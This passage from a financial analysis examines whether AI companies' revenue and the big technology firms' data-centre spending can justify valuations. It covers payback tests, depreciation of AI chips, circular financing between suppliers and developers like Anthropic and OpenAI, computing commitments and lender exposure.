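New users alone probably can't bring in the revenue that Anthropic's price requires. Mauboussin and Callahan cite an estimate that 16% of people had used a generative AI product by the second half of 2025. If everyone else joined and spent as much as existing users, revenue would grow about sixfold, but Anthropic needs it to grow nineteenfold. Counting people is a crude measure because most of the revenue comes from businesses. Still, to reach that growth, existing customers will have to spend much more, either because the models can do more or because customers find more uses for them.

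The evidence so far that progress is the main cause is suggestive but mixed. The surge of early 2026 followed a clear improvement in coding agents. Anthropic's existing customers have also increased their spending enormously, but a company can do that by giving the same tool to more of its staff, which is diffusion rather than progress. And OpenAI's run-rate stayed flat this autumn after it released GPT-6.2, so a new model doesn't always lead to a new surge. The record since 1950 also already includes many disruptive inventions, as Morgan Stanley points out, so calling AI revolutionary is not enough reason to set the base rates aside.

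How far Anthropic's growth should shift an investor's estimate depends on how much more likely such growth is in a company that will reach the required revenue than in one that won't. If the starting chance of reaching it is 0.1%, the growth would have to be about 1,000 times more likely in a company that will get there to raise that chance to 50%. Nobody can measure this ratio for Anthropic, because hardly any company has grown the way it has. Reasonable people can therefore differ mainly on whether Anthropic is a large company that must slow down like the others or a kind of company that the record doesn't contain.

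### The size of the world economy as a limit

Even in the optimistic view, the size of the world economy limits growth. Customers were spending nearly $200 billion a year on generative AI in August 2026. If that tripled every year, it would reach about $146 trillion after six years, more than the world economy's annual output of roughly $120 trillion. You and Bye call this extrapolation "very naive" and don't offer it as a forecast. The comparison is also loose, because revenue and economic output are measured differently, but a more careful calculation would change the date when spending passes output by only a year or two. Either growth slows well before then, or AI changes the economy so much that today's figures are no longer a useful guide.

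This limit rules out endless tripling, but not the revenue Anthropic needs to justify its share price. That revenue, $1.3 trillion, would be about 1% of today's world output, and the $5 trillion that Damodaran calculates the whole industry would need would be about 4%. Anthropic could grow far more slowly than it has so far and still reach $1.3 trillion.

### What to watch over the next four quarters

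The two views predict different results fairly soon. Combined figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are the most useful, because they don't change when customers switch from one to the other.

| What to watch | If new abilities keep opening new waves | If one wave is levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| Combined run-rate in August 2027 | Over $300 billion | $210 billion or less |
| Combined growth after a major new model | Speeds up within a quarter or two | Keeps slowing while customers switch developers |
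| Spending by customers of more than a year | Rises again as models improve | Levels off |
| Source of new revenue | Increasingly work other than programming | Still mostly programming |

Going from November's $131 billion to more than $300 billion would require growth of about 32% a quarter, up from about 25% between August and November. Growth could also fall short because of price cuts or a shortage of computing capacity. Figures for usage, prices and capacity would help distinguish these causes from a real fall in demand.

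Anthropic's growth over the coming year will also affect how unusual its later growth would have to be. If its $81 billion run-rate triples by next autumn, it will need to grow about 20% a year for the following nine years, a rate between those of Alphabet's and Amazon's best decades, though from a much larger base. If the run-rate grows by 50% instead, it will need to grow about 30% a year, faster than in Amazon's best decade.

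## Judging whether data-centre spending will pay for itself

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The largest technology companies pay for these assets before they know how much revenue AI will bring in, so they can lose money even if AI sells well. Whether the spending pays off depends on how much computing they sell, the price they charge, and how many years the equipment brings in revenue.

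### Spending by company

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 and plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. The 2025 figures below come from the companies' own results. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its 2025 figure is the sum of the four calendar quarters.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 plan | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128 billion | $220 billion | 72% |
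| Alphabet | $91 billion | $195–205 billion | 113–124% |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | about $170 billion | 44% |
| Meta | $72 billion | $135–145 billion | 87–101% |
| **Total** | **about $410 billion** | **$720–740 billion** | **76–80%** |

The companies define capital spending slightly differently. Microsoft and Meta, for example, include some leased equipment. The total leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave and everyone else who is building. Goldman Sachs put AI-related capital spending by all companies at about $765 billion in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion by 2031, according to Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*

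Spending plans grew during the year. Amazon announced plans to spend $200 billion in February and raised that figure by 10% in July (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet's guidance was about $180 billion when a Morgan Stanley analyst, in an interview that Alphabet published, asked its finance chief how she judges the return on such sums. Alphabet now expects to spend $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

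None of the four companies says how much of this spending is for AI. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites, although most of it is for its cloud business. Microsoft gives the most useful breakdown. *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that about 75% of Microsoft's spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, up from 50% a year earlier. Some of those processors do ordinary cloud work, and Microsoft said that higher memory and storage prices had added to the cost, so part of the increase bought no extra capacity. The $740 billion is therefore an upper limit on the four companies' AI spending. If a fifth of it were for other things, every requirement calculated from it below would fall by a fifth.

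### Spending more cash than the business brings in

Free cash flow has turned negative at three of the four companies.

| July–September 2026 | Capital spending | Share of revenue | Share of operating cash | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 40% | 121% | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 54% | 106% | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | 49% | – | positive |
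| Amazon | $75.9 billion | 38% | 125% (12 months) | −$42.4 billion (12 months) |

Alphabet's figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). A year earlier, its capital spending was 23% of revenue. The third quarter slightly exaggerates the problem, because tax payments, unpaid customer bills, a build-up of stock and similar items used $17.4 billion of cash. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Such items tend to even out over time, so the first nine months of 2026 are a better guide. In that period, Alphabet's operations brought in $127 billion and it spent $132 billion.

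The gap will probably widen in 2027. At the pace of those nine months, Alphabet's operations bring in about $170 billion a year. Even if that amount grew by 30%, it would fall about $80 billion short of the planned $300 billion.

Amazon's free cash flow turned negative faster. It was $11.2 billion for 2025, according to the results Amazon (2026) published in February. By September 2026 the twelve-month figure was −$42.4 billion, and Amazon (2026) attributes the change mainly to investment in AI. The core business isn't the cause, since operating cash flow rose 29% over the past year.

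Meta's deficit is small (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*), and Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes it to billions of dollars in legal settlements as well as AI spending. Microsoft is the exception, and it spent less in the quarter than the $50 billion or more it had forecast, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. It expects to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter.

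Because their free cash flow is negative, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta now depend partly on savings, lenders or new shareholders to keep building at this rate. That does not show that the investment is bad, since a company also has to pay for a profitable factory before earning anything from it.

### The payback test

To pay for itself, a data centre must earn enough revenue each year to cover a share of its upfront cost, its running costs, and the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

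**revenue needed per year = capital spending / useful life + running costs + capital spending × required return**

The table applies this to $740 billion of spending at a required return of 10%, leaving out running costs. The last column adds the $410 billion spent in 2025.

| Useful life | Cost recovered each year | Return at 10% | Needed for 2026 spending | Needed for 2025 and 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
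| 6 years | $123 billion | $74 billion | $197 billion | $307 billion |
| 5 years | $148 billion | $74 billion | $222 billion | $345 billion |
| 3 years | $247 billion | $74 billion | $321 billion | $498 billion |

This simple version slightly overstates the amount needed, because it charges 10% on the full original cost every year even though revenue has already repaid part of it. An exact calculation, like the one for a mortgage with equal payments, gives $170 billion, $195 billion and $298 billion for one year's spending. The test also spreads the cost of buildings over too few years, since they last for decades. If a quarter of the money goes on assets that last 15 years, as Microsoft's breakdown suggests it might, the figures in the simple version drop to $179 billion, $197 billion and $271 billion.

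Running costs, by contrast, raise the amount a data centre must earn. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has put the cost of an AI data centre that uses one gigawatt of power at $50 billion to $60 billion. At $70 per megawatt-hour, a year's electricity for it would cost about $0.6 billion. Under the simple test, a $50 billion site must earn $13.3 billion a year for six years to pay for itself, so electricity adds only about 5%. Staff, repairs and sales add further costs, but the equipment is by far the largest cost, so the result depends heavily on how long it stays useful.

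The revenue requirement for 2026 covers only what the companies buy that year, and they will need further revenue to pay for the data centres they buy in 2027 and each later year. If they spent $740 billion every year, the total required would level off at $1.0 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year. The equipment's useful life would then make little difference to the total, because equipment that wears out sooner costs more per year but less of it is in use at any time.

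These figures are for revenue from selling computing power, and AI users would have to spend more than that. If sellers of AI products typically spent 58% of their revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, $197 billion of computing revenue would require about $340 billion of spending on AI products, and $1.0 trillion to $1.2 trillion would require $1.7 trillion to $2.0 trillion.

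That is still far below the $5 trillion a year that Damodaran calculated AI companies would need within ten years to justify their share prices. The data centres could therefore pay for themselves and shareholders who bought at 2026 prices could still lose money.

### What cloud revenue shows so far

Growth in cloud companies' total revenue gives a rough check. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud was about $39 billion higher than a year earlier, or $157 billion at a yearly rate. Their owners spent about $338 billion on capital projects in 2025. On the simple test, that spending requires $90 billion a year if the assets last six years, or $146 billion a year if they last three. The growth in revenue exceeds both figures.

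This counts in favour of the spending, but the margin is smaller than it looks. Some of the growth came from ordinary cloud business, and some of Google's came from selling its own AI chips outright. The growth also has to cover running costs. AI developers pay for much of their computing with investors' money, which they can't do for ever.

The same three companies plan to spend up to $595 billion in 2026. That requires another $159 billion a year of revenue if the equipment lasts six years, or $258 billion if it lasts three. Cloud revenue would have to grow by at least as many dollars as it did over the past year, and possibly by two-thirds more.

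Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicts growth of more than 40% at Amazon Web Services in both 2027 and 2028. A 40% rise from its current revenue of $184 billion a year would add $74 billion. Amazon's $220 billion of spending requires $59 billion of extra annual revenue if the equipment lasts six years, $66 billion if it lasts five and $95 billion if it lasts three. So if Jassy is right, Amazon passes the test, before counting running costs, as long as its equipment earns for five years or more. Jassy has an interest in sounding confident, but his forecast is specific enough for investors to check.

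Profit is a stricter measure than revenue because it is what remains after running costs and depreciation. Amazon Web Services made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter, $6.4 billion more than a year earlier. At a yearly rate the increase is about $26 billion, or 12% of the $211 billion that all of Amazon invested over the past twelve months. A return of 12% before tax would be roughly enough for the spending to pay for itself. But depreciation on much of the new equipment has barely begun to reduce Amazon's profit.

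Meta is harder to assess because it rents out little computing power, so any benefit has to come through advertising. Its revenue rose 26%, helped by 10% more advertisements shown and a 14% higher average price, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta credits AI for part of this but can't show how much advertising it would have sold without the new data centres. Its costs rose 68%, and operating profit fell 37% to $13.0 billion, according to Meta (2026).

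### How depreciation affects reported profit

The yearly depreciation charge depends on how long a company expects to use an asset. Managers choose that period, within limits that auditors accept, and the choice can move billions of dollars of profit from one year to another.

Suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers. If it expects them to last six years, it charges $10 billion a year against profit. If it expects three years, it charges $20 billion a year. Assuming the longer life raises reported profit by $10 billion in each of the first three years and lowers it by $10 billion in each of the next three. The total cost and the cash paid are the same under both assumptions.

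Assuming a longer life for servers raises reported profit most when spending is growing quickly. If a company buys $60 billion of servers in the first year, $120 billion in the second and $240 billion in the third, its third-year depreciation charge is $70 billion on a six-year schedule and $140 billion on a three-year one. The longer schedule therefore makes that year's profit before tax $70 billion higher. If spending then stayed at $240 billion a year, the annual charge would eventually be $240 billion on either schedule.

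If the servers are useless after three years, a company on the six-year schedule still has half their cost on its books. It must then deduct that amount from profit all at once, which is called a write-off.

All four companies lengthened the lives they assume for servers in the years before the AI boom or during it.

| Company | Earlier assumption | Later changes | Assumption at the end of 2025 |
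|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 3 years | 4 years in 2021, 6 years in 2023 | 6 years |
| Microsoft | 3 years | 4 years in 2020, 6 years in 2022 | 6 years |
| Amazon | 3 years | 4 years in 2020, 5 in 2022, 6 in 2024 | 5 years for some servers, 6 for others |
| Meta | 4 years | 4.5 years in 2022, 5 in 2023, 5.5 in 2025 | 5.5 years |

Alphabet lengthened the assumed life of its equipment in 2023, which cut that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion. Meta estimated that a similar change in 2025 would cut its depreciation by $2.9 billion. But companies that buy similar equipment can disagree about how long it lasts. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers on the same date that Meta lengthened its own, explaining that technology was developing faster, particularly in AI.

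Depreciation also lags behind spending. A company doesn't start depreciating a data centre until it begins to use it, so money spent on unfinished sites doesn't reduce profit yet. Alphabet's depreciation in the third quarter was $8.4 billion, up 49%, while its capital spending was six times as large and had more than doubled. If 60% of the roughly $200 billion it plans to spend in 2026 goes on servers, about the same share as in 2025, those servers alone will add $20 billion a year to its costs if depreciated over six years, or $40 billion if depreciated over three. The difference equals about 12% of Alphabet's current operating profit.

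### How long AI chips keep earning

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that the large technology companies were overstating their profits this way. Nvidia releases new chips every year or so, and Burry thought two to three years was a realistic life. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 this would inflate profits by about 27% at Oracle and 21% at Meta.

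Spread evenly, Burry's $176 billion is about $59 billion a year, or between 11% and 12% of the current combined operating profit of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. His total included Oracle, so the effect on those four would be a little smaller. But spending plans have risen since he wrote, so the same method would now give a higher total.

Nvidia replied in a memo to financial analysts that its customers assume their chips last four to six years because that matches their experience. It said chips it launched in 2020 were still heavily used. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC that all his company's chips of that generation were booked. He also said that when a contract ended for a group of newer chips, first sold in 2022, another customer took them at 95% of the original price. Both companies would suffer if investors accepted Burry's argument, but Intrator's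 example is hard to reconcile with a life of two or three years. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without being profitable.

He is right that these are different things. Suppose an old chip rents for $2 an hour and it and its cooling use 10 cents of electricity an hour. Even if the rent fell by 90%, to 20 cents, its owner would earn more by leaving it on than by switching it off. But the chip could run for many years and still never earn back what it cost.

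So a company can be right that its chips will last six years and still have overpaid for them, because how fast rents fall matters as much as how long the chips last. Under the exact version of the payback test, $740 billion of equipment must earn $170 billion a year if rents stay level for six years. If rents instead fall by 25% a year, the equipment must earn $288 billion in its first year, almost as much as the $298 billion a year required with level rents and a three-year life.

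Anthropic paid a premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, which is the best price evidence from that year and favours the companies. If rents were falling as fast as Burry's argument implies, a customer renting at the last minute should usually pay less than one who signed earlier. Some of the premium was for flexibility, and Anthropic is only one customer, but it would not have had to pay a premium if the market were full of unwanted chips.

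A shortage of electricity can lead owners to replace chips early, even when demand for computing is strong. Power was the main limit on new capacity in early 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Customers will rent old chips while they can't get enough computing. But if an owner has a fixed supply of electricity and a new chip does three times as much work with the same power, replacing a working chip may be more profitable than keeping it.

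### Earlier estimates of the revenue needed

Several firms published their own versions of the payback test before 2026. Their results differ mainly because they cover different amounts of spending.

In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia expected Nvidia's data-centre chip sales to reach $150 billion a year by the end of 2024. He doubled that to cover buildings, electricity and other costs, then doubled it again so that the companies renting the computing power could earn a 50% gross margin. By his estimate, each year of spending at that level would need to bring in $600 billion of revenue to pay for itself.

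The consulting firm Bain estimated in September 2025 that meeting demand for computing would take $500 billion of capital spending a year by 2030, and that companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to afford it. Bain expected revenue to fall $800 billion short even if businesses spent all their savings from AI on more AI. Two months later, analysts at the bank JPMorgan calculated that a 10% return on the investment they expected up to 2030 would require about $650 billion in annual revenue indefinitely.

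Damodaran estimated that AI products and services were bringing in about $250 billion a year as of November 2026. None of the three targets has been met, though only Bain's had a date. The table shows the growth needed to reach each target by late 2030.

| Estimate | Revenue required | Yearly growth needed from $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2024 | $600 billion | 24% |
| JPMorgan, 2025 | $650 billion | 27% |
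| Bain, 2025 | $2 trillion | 68% |

Current growth is well above the first two rates. But Cahn's target looks within reach partly because it is out of date. Nvidia's data-centre revenue has risen to $89 billion a quarter. Cahn's method, which quadruples a year of sales, now gives about $1.4 trillion in required revenue. If one year's chips earn for six years, they alone need to support about $240 billion of revenue a year, close to the total revenue of AI products today.

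Four companies alone plan to spend $740 billion in 2026, almost 50% more than Bain expected the whole industry to spend in 2030. At Bain's ratio of four dollars of revenue for each dollar of capital spending, they would need about $3 trillion in revenue. That ratio is probably too cautious for a period of fast building, but Alphabet and Meta fall well short of it, with about $2.50 and $1.85 of revenue per dollar of capital spending.

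Demand and prices remain uncertain, and no formula can supply them. Wang and Chen similarly say that payback calculations depend on how long the equipment remains useful, how fully it is used, and what customers will pay.

### What usually follows heavy investment

In *Capital Investments and Stock Returns* (2004), Sheridan Titman, John Wei and Feixue Xie found that shares in US companies that had sharply raised their capital spending tended to do worse afterwards than shares in similar companies. They measured the increase by comparing each company's capital spending, as a share of its sales, with its own average over the previous three years.

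The effect was strongest at companies with plenty of cash and little debt, whose managers are freest to spend. It appeared only when hostile takeovers were rare. The three economists concluded that some managers build too much and that investors are slow to notice. Until recently, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft also had plenty of cash and little debt, and the founders' special voting shares make a hostile takeover of Alphabet or Meta practically impossible.

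In *Asset Growth and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2008), Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Michael Schill sorted US companies into ten groups by how fast their total assets (everything a company owns) had grown in the previous year. Between 1968 and 2003, the slowest-growing group returned an average of 18% in the following year and the fastest-growing group 5%, with larger companies given more weight. Alphabet would now rank among the fast growers. Its assets rose from $595 billion to $1,003 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although part of the increase was money it had raised but not yet spent.

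These results don't prove that heavy investment is a mistake. When investors are willing to accept low returns, more projects are worth building, so high investment can be followed by low returns even when managers have made no mistake. The averages also combine thousands of companies, many of which expanded by buying rivals instead of building. And a company's shares can do badly after a good investment if investors had expected a better one and already bid up the price.

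The strongest reason to expect a better result this time is that customers are waiting for the capacity. Jassy said Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and customers take the capacity almost as fast. 财联社 reports that a lack of computing power has held back Microsoft's AI business for several years. Customers have also signed contracts for future services worth $578 billion at Amazon Web Services, according to 华尔街见闻's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), and $677 billion at Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. Amazon's total equals about three years of cloud revenue at the current rate. The companies will collect this money only if their customers can pay, and some of the largest are AI developers that still lose money.

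A shortage today is also weaker evidence about 2028 than it seems. Data centres take a year or more to build, so each company orders now to meet later demand, and each is counting the same waiting customers. If five companies each build enough to serve them all, the shortage can turn into a glut when the sites open. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* compares AI's need for investment to that of railways, which went through several such cycles. Railway investors at least owned track that remained useful for decades, whereas most of Microsoft's spending now goes on equipment that lasts about six years at best. If supply overtakes demand, the price of renting computing power for short periods should fall early, well before the companies shorten their depreciation schedules or write anything off.

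## Tracing who pays whom and who would bear a loss

AI developers get some of their money from the companies that sell them chips and computing power. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. The supplier reports revenue from those sales and, if the customer's value rises, a gain on its stake in the customer. How much this matters depends on how much money comes from outside the circle, and on who would lose if the customer stopped paying.

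### Amazon's deal with Anthropic

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. In April 2026, it agreed to invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon Web Services over ten years. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the contract's minimum is $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036.

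If spread evenly, that minimum is $11 billion a year, so Anthropic would send the first $5 billion back to Amazon within six months. Amazon Web Services keeps about 39% of its revenue as operating profit. If its business with Anthropic is equally profitable, the $5 billion that Amazon invested becomes $5 billion of revenue and about $1.9 billion of operating profit. Amazon also keeps the shares. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that the value Amazon reported for its original $8 billion stake had reached $60.6 billion by February 2026. Amazon had not received that gain in cash.

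But Amazon can't be supplying most of the money that Anthropic pays it. Even if Amazon provides the full $25 billion, that will cover only 23% of the $110 billion. Customers, other investors or lenders have to provide the rest. The table compares this with two other deals, using figures from *Anthropic IPO Preview* and a Reuters report published by KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

| Suppliers investing in Anthropic | Investment | Anthropic's purchases | Investment as a share of purchases |
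|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, April 2026 | up to $25 billion | at least $110 billion | up to 23% |
| Microsoft and Nvidia, November 2025 | up to $15 billion | $30 billion | up to 50% |
| Advanced Micro Devices, 2026 | up to $5 billion | over $20 billion | up to 25% |

### When supplier money overstates demand

Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers. If a tractor maker lends a farmer the money for a tractor and the farmer repays it with income from the harvest, the sale is sound. The sale overstates demand if the farmer can repay only by borrowing more from the tractor maker, because sales will fall when the lending stops.

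Grogan argues that AI deals are unsound. In this account, cloud companies set a high price for a developer's shares, and later investors treat that price as a floor. A supplier that earns money from the developer's computing bill also has little reason to push the developer to reduce it.

Later evidence weakens both points. Investors that don't sell computing power led the funding rounds that valued Anthropic at $183 billion and $380 billion, although the second round included some of Microsoft's and Nvidia's money. Public buyers then paid far more in November. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing has more than quadrupled since early 2025, which would be surprising if nobody had pressed it to economise.

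The developers' cash flows are a more direct test. Anthropic made an adjusted profit in the third quarter, so customers' payments could have covered all its computing and other cash costs. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to a report by The Information that Forlini cites. If its revenue is about $35 billion, it will spend around $80 billion, and customers will cover about 44% of that.

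Assuming Anthropic spends about as much as the $53 billion it is likely to earn, customers will cover roughly two-thirds of the two companies' combined 2026 spending. Investors and lenders have to cover the rest, and only some of those investors are suppliers. A third is enough to affect chip and cloud sales, but most of the demand does not depend on suppliers' money.

However, some of the customers' payments come from inside the circle. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models. Start-ups that depend on investors' money are customers too.

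### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to buy

A purchase commitment here is a contract to buy computing power in future years. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. Reported totals for Anthropic's commitments ranged from $518 billion to $901 billion within six weeks, because the reports counted different contracts and Anthropic kept signing new ones.

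| Date and source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, KSL | $518 billion | Deals with six partners |
| 26 October, Forlini | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026–27, plus capacity starting in 2028–31 |
| 26 October, Kahn | up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| 2 November, Rijo | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |

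The latest total is $900.9 billion, from the amended prospectus of 10 November (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)).

The September figure is the sum of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for leases of Broadcom equipment, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's xAI and about $20 billion for Advanced Micro Devices. By November, the commitments to Google, Microsoft and SpaceX had grown by a total of about $60 billion, bringing the sum to $578 billion. The other $323 billion must come mainly from new or larger leases and from smaller cloud suppliers. It may also include extra Google capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic estimates at $125 billion to $150 billion and leaves out of its main table of obligations.

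About 80% of the September total was take-or-pay or impossible to cancel, all of it in deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom. Anthropic could cancel most of the xAI deals with 90 days' notice. The share is harder to establish for the November total of $900.9 billion. Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft had reached $276.2 billion, or 31%. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, or 49%. The true share is probably higher, because that count covers only $671.5 billion of contracts and most of those missing appear to be leases.

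Anthropic can still leave the three cloud contracts if the supplier seriously breaches them, and it can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. But its own customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases at the end of June, according to Kahn.

OpenAI publishes no such list. The often-reported $750 billion is what it planned in July to spend on computing by 2030, up from an earlier $600 billion (Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). An investor presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). A company can cut a plan more easily than a contract. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts, including optional maximum amounts, but most have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much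 of this OpenAI could avoid paying.

### What a year of flat revenue would do

Anthropic has committed to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. In the third quarter, it spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue. At that ratio, $70.7 billion buys enough computing to support revenue of $122 billion, 50% more than October's run-rate of $81 billion.

The table compares Anthropic's cash surplus or shortfall over the year, if it buys only what it has promised to buy, with that of a company that could adjust its computing bill to 58% of revenue. Both have other cash costs of $18 billion, which is Anthropic's third-quarter rate over a full year.

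| Revenue over the year | Fixed computing bill | Adjustable computing bill |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion (20% below October's run-rate) | −$24 billion | +$9 billion |
| $81 billion (flat) | −$8 billion | +$16 billion |
| $122 billion (50% above) | +$33 billion | +$33 billion |
| $162 billion (double) | +$73 billion | +$50 billion |

Anthropic would be $24 billion worse off with flat revenue than if it could adjust its bill. If revenue doubled, it would be $23 billion better off, provided the capacity it has ordered could serve that many customers.

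Anthropic's annual payments also rise after the first year. It expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall due before the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year until the end of 2030, the total shortfall would be about $185 billion. Anthropic's cash of roughly $250 billion after its share offering would cover that, so it could keep paying its suppliers for years after growth stopped. Its shareholders would lose money much sooner, because investors would not value a company that had stopped growing at $2.2 trillion.

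Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile, which he expects actual growth to beat about nine times in ten. The calculation is consistent with his statement, although Anthropic signed many of its largest contracts after he spoke.

OpenAI has less room for error. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last less than three years at the 2026 rate of spending. The July presentation projected that OpenAI would use $278 billion of cash in total, so it will need much more from investors or lenders even if its plan succeeds. It has recently had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round.

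City AM's *The AI bubble has a name* recounts an April press report that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told colleagues the company might struggle to pay for future computing contracts if revenue growth did not pick up. Friar and the chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can".

### How much the cloud companies depend on two customers

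OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion in computing contracts that AIStockWire counts. The table compares their contracts with the total future revenue that three of the cloud companies have under contract.

| Supplier | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic | All contracted future revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $295 billion | $677 billion | 44% |
| Amazon | $248 billion | $578 billion | 43% |
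| Oracle | about $300 billion | $523 billion (November 2025) | 57% |

These shares are upper estimates because the contract figures are original face values and the developers have already used some of the capacity. Oracle is the most exposed because its entire $300 billion comes from OpenAI and it has a smaller business than the others to absorb a loss. Alphabet's known exposure is to Anthropic, which owes it at least $121.3 billion by July 2033. Sean calculates that this averages $16.5 billion a year, or about 13% of Google Cloud's current revenue.

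If a developer stopped paying, a cloud company could rent the capacity to someone else, and might lose little while computing power is scarce. But a developer is most likely to default when demand is weak, and the capacity it left unused would then push rental prices down further.

### Lenders and guarantors

Loans and leases pay for a growing share of new AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Funds managed by Apollo, Blackstone and several banks committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy Google-designed AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, but its liability is reportedly capped at $29 billion. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion are repaid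 last and have no guarantee, so they charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt.

Suppose Anthropic defaulted while it owed the full $34.5 billion, and the used chips sold for half that amount. The guaranteed lenders would receive all $17.25 billion from the sale, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $12.75 billion. The other lenders would lose their $4.5 billion. Broadcom would bear about three-quarters of the loss, just after losing a major customer and perhaps while others were cutting their orders.

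The remaining $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres that the operator Fluidstack will rent on Anthropic's behalf. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Forkast puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt at $71 billion, including a second deal, for $36 billion, that was still preliminary. Because separate companies owe this money, it doesn't appear as Anthropic's own borrowing.

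Nvidia has taken on a similar risk with OpenAI. In early 2026, it reduced a planned $100 billion investment to a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). In August, it agreed to back the first phase of an OpenAI project in Ohio with up to $105 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). That is almost as much as Nvidia's profit in its last financial year. Leases also add to the cloud companies' obligations. Amazon has signed $165 billion of leases that have not yet started.

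In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, and that about half the money would come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. It warned that losses on this lending could make a fall in share prices more dangerous for the financial system. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated in January 2026 that private credit funds had lent AI-related companies more than $200 billion, at interest rates close to what other borrowers paid. They concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much profit. Both assessments came before most of the deals described here.

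### The share falls of 4 December 2026

The report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled gave investors a reason to reconsider these links. Nvidia's shares fell about 8% that day and CoreWeave's about 12%, while Anthropic's were roughly flat, according to Forlini. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had testified at a public Senate Banking Committee hearing the day before, and the turmoil around the company was also pushing down technology shares.

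After a similar report about OpenAI in April, shares in SoftBank, a large OpenAI investor, fell almost 12%, CoreWeave 7.1%, Oracle 6.5%, and Nvidia and Broadcom between 3% and 4%, according to City AM. Nvidia's fall was about half of CoreWeave's. If the same ratio held in December and the OpenAI report caused all of CoreWeave's fall, the report would account for roughly five to seven percentage points of Nvidia's 8% fall. The true figure is probably lower, because Nvidia's troubles and that day's weak employment figures could also have hurt CoreWeave.

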